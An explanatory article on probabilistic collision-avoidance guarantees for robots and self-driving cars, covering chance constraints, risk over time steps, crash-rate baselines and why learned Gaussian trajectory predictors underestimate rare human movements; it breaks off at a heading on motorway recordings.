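# Probabilistic safety guarantees for robots around people, and over-confidence in learned uncertainty

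## How a prediction of human movement becomes a safety guarantee

A probabilistic safety guarantee states that a machine moving among people will avoid colliding with them for a given period, with at least a given probability. Engineers write such guarantees for self-driving cars, small drones, mobile robots, and robot arms that share a workspace with a person. These machines have to act without knowing what the people around them will do, so they predict where each person will go, attach probabilities to the prediction, and choose movements that make a collision unlikely.

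A robot moving around people cannot be certain of avoiding a collision. A car surrounded by other cars, for example, cannot rule out that one of them will drive into it, whatever it does (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). The safety guarantee is therefore a probability, calculated from a model of human behaviour that engineers have usually fitted to recordings of people walking or driving. Such a model can describe ordinary behaviour well but be badly wrong about unusual behaviour, and its errors carry over into the guarantee. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (Cheng, Murray and Burdick, 2021) compared several common models with recorded motorway driving and found that their probabilities for rare movements were often wrong by several orders of magnitude.

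### One planning cycle

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a planner for a small quadcopter that has to cross a room where a person is walking. The person moves at about 1 metre per second, and the planner assumes the quadcopter moves at no more than 0.25. At that speed the quadcopter can't dodge at the last moment, so it has to predict where the person will go.

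The cycle begins with motion-capture cameras, which record the person's position on the floor about 235 times a second. Software works out the person's heading from successive positions. A prediction model then assumes that the person wants to reach some known spot by the most direct route, and it gives higher probability to steps that fit this aim. A parameter β, the model confidence, sets how strongly it favours those steps. From each place where the person might be at one moment, the model spreads probability over the places they could reach by the next. Repeating this calculation gives a probability map of the floor for every future moment in the planning window.

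Many systems then reduce these maps to a confidence tube, a region over time that should contain the person's future path with probability 1 − δ. The tube usually widens further into the future because prediction errors accumulate. Fisac and colleagues instead work directly from the maps. For each candidate position of the quadcopter, the planner adds up the probability that the person will be in a rectangle around it, and discards the position if the total exceeds 1%. It then builds the route to the goal that takes the least time and distance, using only the remaining positions.

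An aircraft does not follow its planned line exactly, because it has inertia and air pushes it about. Before the flight, a method called FaSTrack computes a box around the planned position that the quadcopter will stay inside as long as disturbances remain within assumed limits. The planner enlarges its rectangle by the size of that box. This part of the safety argument is a worst-case bound and involves no probability. The quadcopter then starts along the route, new measurements of the person arrive, and the cycle repeats. According to Cheng and colleagues, most motion planners replan at a fixed rate, such as once a second.

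### What "safe with probability 1 − δ" means

The rule that the planner obeys is a chance constraint: it keeps the computed collision probability below a limit that the designers choose. For a window that runs from the present time t to a final time T, with limit p, it reads

P(robot and person collide at some time between t and T) ≤ p

A confidence tube offers a simple way to satisfy it. Suppose that the tube contains the person's whole path over the window with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the robot's plan, including the margin for tracking error, stays outside the tube. A collision can then happen only if the person leaves the tube. That departure is a violation. A violation need not end in a collision, but every collision requires one, and so

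P(collision) ≤ P(violation) ≤ δ

Any δ no larger than p is sufficient. The first inequality follows from geometry, but the second is a claim about a human being that neither the planner nor the controller tests. Fisac and colleagues note that a guarantee is tied to the model behind it, and that even "absolute safety" would be absolute only relative to the model.

A guarantee of "safe with probability 1 − δ" therefore depends on several assumptions. The sensors must have located the person correctly, and the tracking bound must hold. The people the robot meets must behave like the people in the data. In many systems, their movement must also be independent of what the robot does. Fisac and colleagues, for example, assume that the person does not react to the quadcopter, so the quadcopter must do all the avoiding. Most importantly, the model must be accurate in the tail of the distribution,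 which contains rare, large deviations, because the edge of a tube with a small δ lies there, far from most of the observations.

Testing that last assumption requires comparing the tubes with people's recorded movements. Coverage is the fraction of actual outcomes that fall inside the predicted region. If δ = 0.05 and people stay inside the tubes in about 9,500 of 10,000 recorded windows, the model is calibrated at that level, meaning that its predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If people left the tubes in 1,500 windows instead of the expected 500, the model would be over-confident. Calibration at one level is very little evidence of calibration at another. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the same 10,000 windows should contain one ten-thousandth of a violation on average, so finding no violations does not show that the tube is wide enough.

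A prediction of where someone will go can also be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the behaviour itself. If a hundred people approach the same fork in a corridor in the same way, some will turn left and some right. More data would measure the proportions better but would not make the next person any more predictable. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's information or flaws in its design, so more data or a better model could reduce it. In one experiment by Fisac and colleagues, people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The prediction software registered their path as erratic, although anyone who could see the floor would have expected it.

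A confidence tube usually represents a model's estimate of how much human movement varies, and that estimate is itself uncertain. A model may estimate the ordinary spread of walking paths very precisely but contain almost no information about how often a person suddenly turns round, and its tube won't show that one estimate is much better supported than the other.

### Adding up risk over time steps

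The chance constraint limits the probability of a collision at any time in the window, but planners usually calculate the risk at separate moments. Limiting the risk at each moment is easier, and many planners do this, but *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) points out that it does not bound the probability of a collision over the whole window. If the risk is just under 1% at each of twenty moments, the total could be nearly 20%.

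The standard repair is Boole's inequality. For any events A₁ to A_H,

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_H) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_H)

The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the probabilities of the individual collisions, whether or not they are independent, so a planner can divide its overall limit p among them. *CC-VPSTO* (2024), a paper on online motion planning, describes an equal split in which each of m obstacles gets p/(mH) at each of H time steps. With five pedestrians and twenty steps, an overall limit of 1% becomes 0.01% for each pedestrian at each step. The shares can also be unequal. In the baseline planner that *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) uses for comparison, they are variables in the optimisation, so the planner can give a small share to a pedestrian at the far end of the street.

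Adding up the risk at each time step can make the robot too cautious, by an amount that depends on how finely time is divided. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of stepping into the robot's path and standing there for the rest of the window, while the robot waits on the same spot. The true risk is 1%, but the sum is 20% if the window is divided into twenty steps and 100% if it is divided into a hundred. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) describes how the gap between the bound and the true probability widens as the time steps become denser. This happens because the sum does not account for the strong correlation between where a person is now and where they will be a fraction of a second later. The inequality is still used, for instance in the proofs of *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), which applies to learned, interactive planning.

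Fisac and colleagues take the opposite course. They call the sum's near relative, an assumption of independence between moments, unrealistic and overly conservative, and use the single most dangerous moment as an estimate for the whole trajectory. The true value lies between the two:

largest P(A_k) ≤ P(collision at some step) ≤ sum of all P(A_k)

The largest term is exactly right for a person who steps out and stands still, but it can be too low by a factor of nearly twenty for someone who might cut across at any of twenty different moments. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate tends to be optimistic, and argue that constant replanning compensates because the robot can abandon a plan as soon as its risk rises. That is reasonable engineering, but the 1% in their demonstration limits the computed risk at each moment and is not an upper bound for the whole flight.

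### From one window to an hour, a kilometre and a country

However a planner computes δ, it applies to one planning window, but people judge safety over longer periods. Cheng and colleagues use 10-second windows, so an hour contains 360 of them. The expected number of violations over n windows is n × δ, whether or not the windows are independent. At δ = 0.001, that is 0.36 an hour, or about one every three hours. By Boole's inequality again, the probability of at least one violation in the hour is at most 0.36. If the windows are independent, it is about 0.30.

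This count assumes that the windows don't overlap. A robot that replans every second makes 3,600 plans an hour, each with its own δ. Summing δ over every plan would give a total ten times as large, but that would be far too pessimistic, since the robot carries out only the first second of each plan. If a guarantee doesn't state which count it uses, the risk it allows is ambiguous by a factor of ten.

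The table converts hours into kilometres using the average speed of American drivers in 2024. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025), a research charity that surveys these drivers, reports that they drove 2.95 trillion miles in 96 billion hours that year. That is an average of about 31 miles (49 km) per hour, or 137 metres in a 10-second window. The last column shows the result if all of that driving took place at the given δ.

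| δ per 10-second window | Violations per hour | Mean time between violations | Mean distance between violations | Violations per year across all US driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.36 | 2.8 hours | 137 km | 35 billion |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 28,000 hours | 1.4 million km | 3.5 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 280,000 hours | 14 million km | 350,000 |

At twice the speed, the distances between failures double while the times between them stay the same. A rate per kilometre therefore makes a fast vehicle look safer, and a δ worked out for city traffic needs a new conversion to give a rate per kilometre on a motorway.

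Some published targets can't be converted to a probability per 10 seconds without more information. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) lists 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft, 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects, and a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for self-driving cars, a level that half of the respondents in a survey found acceptable. The aircraft target is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per 10 seconds. Converting the other two requires knowing how many items the robot handles per hour and how much the population drives.

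### Where the target of 10⁻⁸ comes from

Cheng and colleagues found hardly any work on safe navigation among people that used a δ below 0.001, and for several families of models the lowest value was 0.01 or 0.05. They argue that safety-critical systems need 10⁻⁸. Using figures from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), they estimate that δ for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷ per 10-second window, and they say a trustworthy machine should improve on that by about a factor of ten.

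The figure for human drivers depends on which crashes are counted. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion vehicle miles. The US National Safety Council (NSC) also estimates unreported crashes and puts the total at 13.1 million. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a given car's risk per mile is higher than the number of crashes divided by vehicle miles. At the average speed above, the rates are as follows.

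| Event, US 2024 | Crashes | Crashes per 10 seconds of driving | Vehicles involved per 10 seconds of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including unreported (NSC) | 13.1 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Police-reported crash (NHTSA) | 6.18 million | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Crash with injury (NHTSA) | 1.68 million | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fatal crash (NHTSA) | 36,297 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

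"Below 10⁻⁷" thus fairly describes how often human drivers are in crashes that injure someone, but it understates how often they crash overall. The baseline also changes from year to year, though by much less than a factor of ten. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) reports that the death rate per 100 million miles fell from 1.19 in 2024 to 1.10 in 2025. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, based on the agency's data.

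Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whom Cheng and colleagues cite on the need for very low δ, base their target on deaths. They take the human rate as 10⁻⁶ per hour of driving, roughly three times what the 2024 figures give, and propose 10⁻⁹ per hour for machines because they think society will not accept machines in place of human drivers unless the death rate falls about a thousandfold. Aviation standards and the fatality rate of airbags inspired the number. A car with δ = 10⁻⁸ has 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ violations an hour, so it would meet this second target only if no more than about one violation in 3,600 proved fatal. How strict δ has to be therefore depends on how often violations lead to accidents, which δ does not measure. Neither target follows from a theorem, but the published guarantees stop at 10⁻³, about four powers of ten short of anything comparable with a human driver, and no choice among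 the baselines in the table closes that gap.

Engineers use redundant sensors to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. Cheng and colleagues accept that reasoning for sensing but reject it for predicting people, because independence is not a fair assumption there. Two predictors trained on similar recordings are likely to fail to predict the same swerve.

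### When the safe region leaves no room to move

The obvious response to doubt about δ is to widen the tube. Suppose a pedestrian's sideways position a few seconds from now follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with a standard deviation of half a metre. A region that the person leaves with probability 0.001 reaches 1.6 metres to each side, and one for 10⁻⁸ reaches only 2.9 metres. The extra width hardly matters in an open square, but in a corridor three metres wide the second region covers the whole floor. Cars have the same difficulty. The tube that Cheng and colleagues computed for δ of about 10⁻⁷ extended into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for another car to drive alongside.

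In a crowd, the tubes overlap so much that the planner can find no way forward that satisfies the chance constraint, and the robot stops or makes a long detour that may itself be dangerous. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this in 2010 as the freezing robot problem. Fisac and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as one between safety and *liveness*, the ability to get anything done, and leave designers or operators to decide what collision probability is acceptable in a given place.

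Better prediction alone cannot keep a robot moving through a dense crowd. With no new measurements, the spread of a simple motion forecast grows at every step, so a sharper model or a cap on the spread frees some space in sparse crowds. But *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that even a planner that knows everyone's future path perfectly runs into trouble. As the number of people in a fixed area grows, their paths fill the floor, and the planner's penalty for even the best remaining route rises without bound. Two people walking shoulder to shoulder already force such a robot to go around them, although they would have made room had it come closer. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes the problem both to predictions so wide that they block every movement and to the absence of any model of cooperation.

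People get through crowds because they adjust to one another. Trautman's remedy was a joint model that treats the robot as another walker and lets each path depend a little on all the others. He tested it over 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the full version of his planner.

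Assuming that people ignore the robot keeps the calculation simple and puts no burden on them, but it also makes the robot freeze. Including cooperation in the model complicates a safety guarantee, because the probability of a collision then depends partly on whether people give way, which the model can get wrong. Trautman rejected any model in which everyone yields to the robot, because the planner would then act as if it controlled the crowd. In his joint model, observations gradually outweigh the expectation that people will yield, so as the robot nears someone who is not yielding, the prediction changes and the robot goes round them. A robot at walking pace usually has time for this correction, but a car at 49 km/h may not, because it travels nearly 14 metres every second.

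## Why a model that fits typical behaviour can be wrong about rare behaviour

When δ is small, the training data contain few or no observations near the edge of the confidence tube, so the model's probabilities there come from a formula that engineers chose in advance. Training fits that formula mainly to common behaviour, so the model can assign a sudden swerve a probability hundreds of times too low.

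### How a network learns its uncertainty

Many neural networks that forecast human movement produce a Gaussian distribution for each future moment, an approach that Nix and Weigend proposed for neural networks in general in 1994. For a pedestrian on a floor, the network gives a mean position and a covariance matrix, which together define an ellipse around the most likely spot. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded movements become as probable as possible under its predictions. In practice, the software minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a single coordinate y, with predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ, one observation contributes (apart from a constant)

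½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term grows with σ, so vague predictions cost something. The second grows with the error, and it grows faster when σ is small. If μ is fixed and the total over n similar situations is at its minimum, then

σ² = (1/n) × Σ (y − μ)²

The best σ² is the average squared error. Each observation counts once in that average, so if one movement in a thousand is a swerve, the other 999 largely determine the result. The swerve can make σ a little larger, but a Gaussian has no other parameter for adjusting the tail.

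A network can predict a different σ for each situation, which helps when the person's recent movement gives some warning. But if a pedestrian who is about to turn back walks exactly like one who will carry straight on, the network has to predict the same Gaussian for both.

The training procedure also makes the network learn least from the cases it finds hardest. The slope of the loss with respect to μ is (μ − y)/σ², so an observation with a large predicted σ produces only a small correction. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) describes a "rich-get-richer" dynamic, in which the network responds to a bad prediction by raising σ instead of improving μ, and the points it already predicts well continue to supply most of the learning signal. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues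 (2022) built a synthetic example in which training got stuck at very poor estimates. Their remedy multiplies each observation's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which gives points with high predicted variance more influence. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) describes the usual result as inaccurate means and inflated variances. Inflated variances don't cause over-confidence by themselves, because they make a tube too wide for ordinary movement.

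### The assumed shape sets the tail

Once training has fixed the mean and the covariance, the Gaussian formula supplies every tail probability. The nσ ellipse contains all positions within n standard deviations of the mean, where the standard deviation depends on the direction. In two dimensions, the squared distance measured this way follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability of landing outside the ellipse is

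P(outside nσ) = exp(−n²/2)

That is about 61% for 1σ, 13.5% for 2σ and 1.1% for 3σ. Turning the formula round gives the size of ellipse that a planner needs for a chosen δ at one moment:

n = √(2 ln(1/δ))

The ellipse must extend 3.7 standard deviations for δ = 0.001 and 6.1 for δ = 10⁻⁸. It grows so little only because of the n² in the exponent, which is an assumption of the model and was not estimated from recordings of pedestrians. Other kinds of model also make assumptions about the shape of the distribution. For example, the Boltzmann model of human choice assumes that inefficient steps are exponentially unlikely.

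### A worked example

For example, people's sideways deviation from their predicted path might follow a Gaussian with mean 0, whose variance is 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 25 in the remaining case. The standard deviations are then 1 and 5, so if one unit is 10 cm, most people typically stray by about 10 cm and the rare person by about half a metre.

An engineer who doesn't know this fits a single Gaussian by minimising the NLL. Its variance is

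0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 25 = 1.024

The rare behaviour increases the model's standard deviation by 1.2%, to about 1.012. The table compares the model's probability of a deviation beyond nσ, in either direction, with the true probability.

| Threshold | Stated by the model | Actually occurs | Actual ÷ stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4.6% | 4.4% | 0.96 |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 0.29% | 1.1 |
| 4σ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 |
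| 5σ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | over 500 |
| 6σ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | over 100,000 |

The model slightly overestimates how often deviations exceed 2σ and slightly underestimates how often they exceed 3σ. In 10,000 observations, it predicts 27 deviations beyond 3σ and an average of 29 occur, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. At 5σ, however, it underestimates the probability by a factor of more than 500.

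Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the error comes from using a single Gaussian. As the data grows, the fitted standard deviation converges to 1.012, and the ratios in the table stay the same.

If the engineer now builds a region for δ = 10⁻⁸ using the model, it will reach 5.8 units to each side. People actually leave that region with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. With 10-second windows, that means a violation about every 11 hours of driving instead of every 280,000 hours. A region that achieved 10⁻⁸ would have to reach 22 units, nearly four times as far, so even doubling the margin would leave the guarantee badly wrong. This example is mild because the rare movements spread around the same centre as the ordinary ones, whereas someone who turns round and walks the other way ends up far from that centre every time.

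### Why the usual scores miss the error

Researchers usually rank trajectory predictors by displacement error. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the whole forecast, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of it. When researchers calculate them from the predicted mean, neither depends on σ. Dividing every predicted σ by ten would make the tubes far too narrow but leave both scores unchanged. Many benchmarks score only the closest of several guesses, which tests whether some guess was good but not whether the model gave it a sensible probability.

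Rare movements also contribute very little to an average. In the worked example, the average distance from the predicted path is 0.801 units with the rare behaviour and 0.798 without it. The NLL takes σ into account, but it is only slightly worse for the single Gaussian (about 1.431 per observation) than for the true distribution (about 1.424). A researcher comparing two networks on a benchmark would probably dismiss a difference of half a per cent.

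The NLL shares this weakness with all proper scoring rules, which are scores whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour, because such a forecast can come arbitrarily close to the best possible score. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) build on this result in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*. They prove that using several scoring rules together does not remove the limitation, which also applies to weighted rules that put more emphasis on extreme outcomes.

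Checking calibration averaged over all outcomes doesn't solve the problem either. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster that is biased upwards half the time and downwards the other half. The two biases cancel, so its central prediction intervals all have the right coverage, but its tail probabilities are wrong. They propose testing the tail directly with an occurrence ratio:

number of outcomes beyond t ÷ sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t

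The ratio should approach 1 as the threshold t rises, and a value above 1 means that the forecasts underestimate extreme events. The last column of the table above shows this ratio for the single Gaussian. Estimating it from data requires a t high enough to reach the tail but low enough that some outcomes exceed it. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding a measure of tail miscalibration to the training loss, because training on weighted scores does not guarantee calibrated tails. That measure also requires extreme outcomes in the data.

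### What happens on recordings of pedestrians

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested how often real pedestrians stay inside the ellipses that such networks predict. It used two standard collections of recordings, ETH and UCY, divided into four scenes called ETH, HOTEL, ZARA and UNIV. Each network received 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The main experiments used 70% of each scene for training and the rest for testing, so the training and test data covered the same places and much the same behaviour.

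The measure ΔESV is the fraction of actual positions inside the nσ ellipse minus the fraction that an ideal Gaussian would contain, which is 0.39 for 1σ, 0.86 for 2σ and 0.99 for 3σ. A negative ΔESV means over-confidence. For Social-LSTM, a well-known network that accounts for the movements of neighbouring pedestrians, the averages over the four scenes were +0.147 at 1σ, −0.077 at 2σ and −0.098 at 3σ. About 54% of positions fell inside the 1σ ellipse instead of 39%, so the network was under-confident about small deviations. Yet only about 89% fell inside the 3σ ellipse instead of 99%, so pedestrians left that region about ten times as often as the Gaussian formula implies.

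A Gaussian fitted to errors that are mostly small and occasionally large produces this pattern, because the large errors increase σ enough to make the centre too wide but not enough to cover the large errors. The shape of the error distribution is probably only part of the explanation. The 3σ ellipse contained the pedestrian about 82% of the time in the ETH scene and 97% in UNIV, and the researchers say that the networks overfitted ETH because it has so little data. Even in UNIV, pedestrians left the ellipse about three times as often as the Gaussian predicts.

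The next table gives the averages for four networks. The "calibration error" is the average size of ΔESV over 100 confidence levels. The first two columns of figures are for networks trained with the standard NLL loss.

| Network | Average displacement error (m) | Calibration error | Inside 3σ, NLL loss | Inside 3σ, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 1.06 | 0.123 | 89% | 93% |
| Social-LSTM | 0.95 | 0.120 | 89% | 94% |
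| Social-STGCNN | 1.48 | 0.138 | 88% | 88% |
| DSTIGCN | 0.56 | 0.109 | 77% | 96% |

DSTIGCN, the newest of the four predictors, had the smallest displacement error and the best average calibration, so an engineer using either of these usual summary measures would have chosen it. But with the NLL loss, it had by far the worst 3σ coverage, meaning that pedestrians left its 3σ region more often than any other predictor's.

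Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues propose the new loss in the last column as a remedy. During training, the software calculates how many standard deviations each pedestrian was from the predicted mean, squares these distances, and compares their distribution with the chi-squared distribution that a correct Gaussian would produce. The loss is the average gap between the two cumulative curves plus a term for the error in the mean position. Average calibration error fell for all four networks, from 0.120 to 0.070 for Social-LSTM and from 0.109 to 0.056 for DSTIGCN. However, the new loss also doubled DSTIGCN's average displacement error, mostly because of the ETH scene.

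An earlier remedy penalised the distances themselves. It raised Social-LSTM's 3σ coverage to about 96%, but the 1σ ellipse contained 74% of positions instead of the expected 39%. The tubes became too wide almost everywhere, which brings back the freezing robot problem. Matching the whole distribution avoids most of this excess width.

The new loss still can't do much to make a δ of 10⁻⁸ reliable. It averages the gap between two curves, and if the true probability beyond some point is 10⁻⁴ while the model gives 10⁻⁸, the gap there is only about 0.0001. Training does little to close it while much larger gaps remain elsewhere. The improvement also depends partly on the scene. When trained on three scenes and tested on the fourth, DSTIGCN had an average calibration error of 0.152 with the new loss. That was better than the old loss's 0.196 in the same test, but worse than the old loss's 0.109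 on familiar scenes.

To test whether better calibration makes a robot safer, the researchers placed a simulated robot in 268 scenarios taken from the recordings and gave its planner each network's predictions. The new loss raised the success rate in ten of the sixteen combinations of network and scene, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. Collisions fell from 29% of scenarios to 15% with Social-STGCNN in UNIV, but rose from 9% to 16% with Social-LSTM in the ETH scene. The robot often took longer to reach its goal. The researchers report that large improvements in calibration tended to come with more successful runs, while small ones made no noticeable difference. In every combination, the robot collided with someone in at least 5% of scenarios, so these experiments measure failures far more common than those a δ of 10⁻⁸ describes.

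### Is a 99% interval the extreme tail?

Networks can do considerably better than this at moderate levels. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict where a person's hand will be over the next second, so that a robot arm can keep its distance. They recorded more than 33,000 one-second sequences of hand movement and trained the network on a combination of the NLL and the squared error. Its predictions one second ahead were off by 7.3 cm on average, compared with about 19 cm for simple linear extrapolation.

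The 90%, 95% and 99% intervals contained 90.7%, 94.3% and 97.6% of the actual positions. Busellato and colleagues call the shortfall at 99% modest and conclude that "extreme-tail uncertainty is still largely captured". The violation rates are less reassuring. The hand left the 90% interval slightly less often than stated, but it left the 95% interval 1.14 times as often and the 99% interval 2.4 times as often. The ratio of actual to stated violations rises with the confidence level, as it does in the worked example. The 99% interval corresponds to δ = 0.01, which is still a million times larger than 10⁻⁸.

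That tail might reach far beyond the average. Hand speed in the recordings averaged 0.17 metres per second, but the highest reading was 7.4, more than forty times as fast. That reading may have come from a real flick of the hand or from a tracking error, and a robot in use has to cope with both.

Approximate uncertainty was still very useful to the controller, which keeps a larger distance when the forecast is less certain. In tests with a wooden hand on a second robot arm, the robot breached its safety distance an average of 0.2 times per run, compared with 7 times when the safety margin left out uncertainty. With a human operator, it averaged 2 breaches per run, against 34 for a predictive controller that ignored uncertainty. Each method had only three runs, with one person making prescribed movements. The controller also caps the extra distance, so that overestimating uncertainty can't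 push the robot too far away, and it may relax the predictive constraint when the forecast is uncertain. These choices are sensible for a robot that has to hand things to people, but because of them the margin doesn't correspond to any stated δ.

### Mixtures, ensembles and generative models

A more flexible distribution can represent rare behaviour, but fitting it still requires examples of that behaviour. A mixture model, for example, adds several Gaussians together, each with its own mean, width and probability. It can represent a pedestrian who may go left or right at a fork without predicting that they will walk into the wall between the two paths. In the worked example, a mixture of two Gaussians has exactly the right form and would recover the true tail with enough data. But 10,000 observations would contain only about ten from the rare group, about three of them beyond 5σ, and the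 width and probability of the second Gaussian would be estimated largely from those three. If the sample contained no rare movements, there would be no data to fit the second Gaussian.

Some predictors use Laplace distributions, whose tails fall off more slowly than a Gaussian's. Fitted to the worked example by the same method, a single Laplace distribution gives a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻³ for deviations beyond 5 of the Gaussian's standard deviations, which is about six times too high. At 10 standard deviations it gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is about thirteen times too low. Switching from a Gaussian to a Laplace distribution therefore moves the point where over-confidence begins further out, but it is impossible to tell whether that is far enough without knowing the actual tail.

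Ensembles deal with a different source of error. Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and treat the disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, added this disagreement to the spread that each network predicts for itself. On motorway recordings, the ensemble reduced average displacement error over five seconds from 0.56 to 0.44 metres. Its predicted regions were somewhat too cautious at most confidence levels, which is safer than being over-confident. After a further correction, the 95% regions contained 95.4% of positions.

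Disagreement between the networks is a useful warning when they extrapolate differently from unfamiliar input, but it doesn't help when networks trained on the same recordings all fail to predict the same swerve. Chugh and Dorn also summarise the combined uncertainty as a single covariance matrix, which again gives an ellipse. They report the corrected coverage only at 95%, and the 685 scenes used for the correction are far too few to support a very low δ.

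Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic trajectories step by step, and each run produces one possible future. They don't assume a simple shape for the distribution of these futures, so in principle it can have any shape. However, small probabilities are hard to estimate from samples. With 256 samples, the smallest non-zero frequency is about 0.4%, and estimating a probability near 10⁻⁸ by counting would take well over 100 million samples for each prediction. Even then, the result would be the event's frequency in the model's output, which may not match its frequency among people.

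*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) turns the diffusion model's output back into Gaussians to get an answer fast enough for a robot. Its system, SCOPE, produces a few likely trajectories, estimates how sharply the probability falls away around each one, and uses that curvature to calculate a Gaussian tube. This takes about 13 milliseconds. In a simulated corridor with twelve pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 92% of runs with SCOPE, compared with 87% when it used 256 samples per prediction. A real robot arm working beside a person collided with the person in 10% of trials with SCOPE, compared with 27% for the better of two sampling methods.

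This is clearly an improvement for ordinary navigation, but the curvature at the peak of a distribution is a poor guide to the tail. In the worked example, the curvature would give a standard deviation of 1.000, even smaller than the 1.012 from the ordinary fit, because the rare group has almost no effect on the shape of the peak. SCOPE rescales its tubes afterwards on separate data, but it chooses the scaling by average NLL, which common cases dominate. Xue and colleagues warn that the tubes may be miscalibrated where the training data are sparse.

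### Training on rare cases

If common cases dominate the fit, engineers can try to give rare ones more influence, which researchers call long-tail trajectory prediction. *CDKFormer* (Lian, Zhang and Li, 2025) measured how unusual each example was in Argoverse 2, a large driving dataset, by combining how badly a trained network predicted it with how rare its end point was. Among the 10% most ordinary examples, 88% of vehicles drove straight on. Among the 10% most unusual, 27% made a clear turn, and vehicles' speeds differed from those of surrounding traffic by an average of 5.6 metres per second, compared with 0.8 among the most ordinary. Remedies include creating variations of rare examples, giving them more weight in the loss, training specialised sub-networks, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to separate different kinds of movement in its internal representation.

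These methods reduce large errors. In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) combined several of them and tested the result on nuScenes, another driving dataset. For the 1% of cases that a baseline model predicted worst, their system's final error two seconds ahead was 1.58 metres, 28.8% lower than the best earlier method's 2.22 metres. On ordinary cases, average displacement error rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16 metres.

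But every model has its own worst cases. When Rao and colleagues ranked the test examples by SAIL's own errors, the closest of five predictions for the worst 1% was still 17.2 metres from the actual position after six seconds, compared with an average of 2.4 metres over all cases. The best competing model's error was 18.8 metres on its own worst 1%, so SAIL reduced the largest errors by 8%, but they remained very large.

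They also found that most hard-to-predict cases are not among those with the highest collision risk. Of the examples in the top 5% on either measure, only 1.4% were in the top 5% on both. Training on the cases the current model predicts worst could therefore miss many of the situations that matter most for safety.

In this research, "long tail" includes much more common events than it does in a safety guarantee. One case in a hundred is common enough to collect, label and learn from, while one in 100 million may never appear in any training set. The evaluation of SAIL also uses displacement errors, so it doesn't measure how often the actual movement left a region of stated probability. Giving rare cases more weight can make that probability harder to interpret. If engineers show a network ten times as many swerves as occur on the road, it may learn to recognise them better, but it may also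 predict them about ten times too often unless the engineers correct for the change, which requires knowing how often people really swerve.

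## Testing stated probabilities against motorway driving

Cheng and colleagues measured how small δ can become before a model's stated probabilities stop matching what drivers on German motorways do. They tested the models in easier conditions than a car would meet in traffic, so that unfamiliar situations could not explain a failure.

### The recordings

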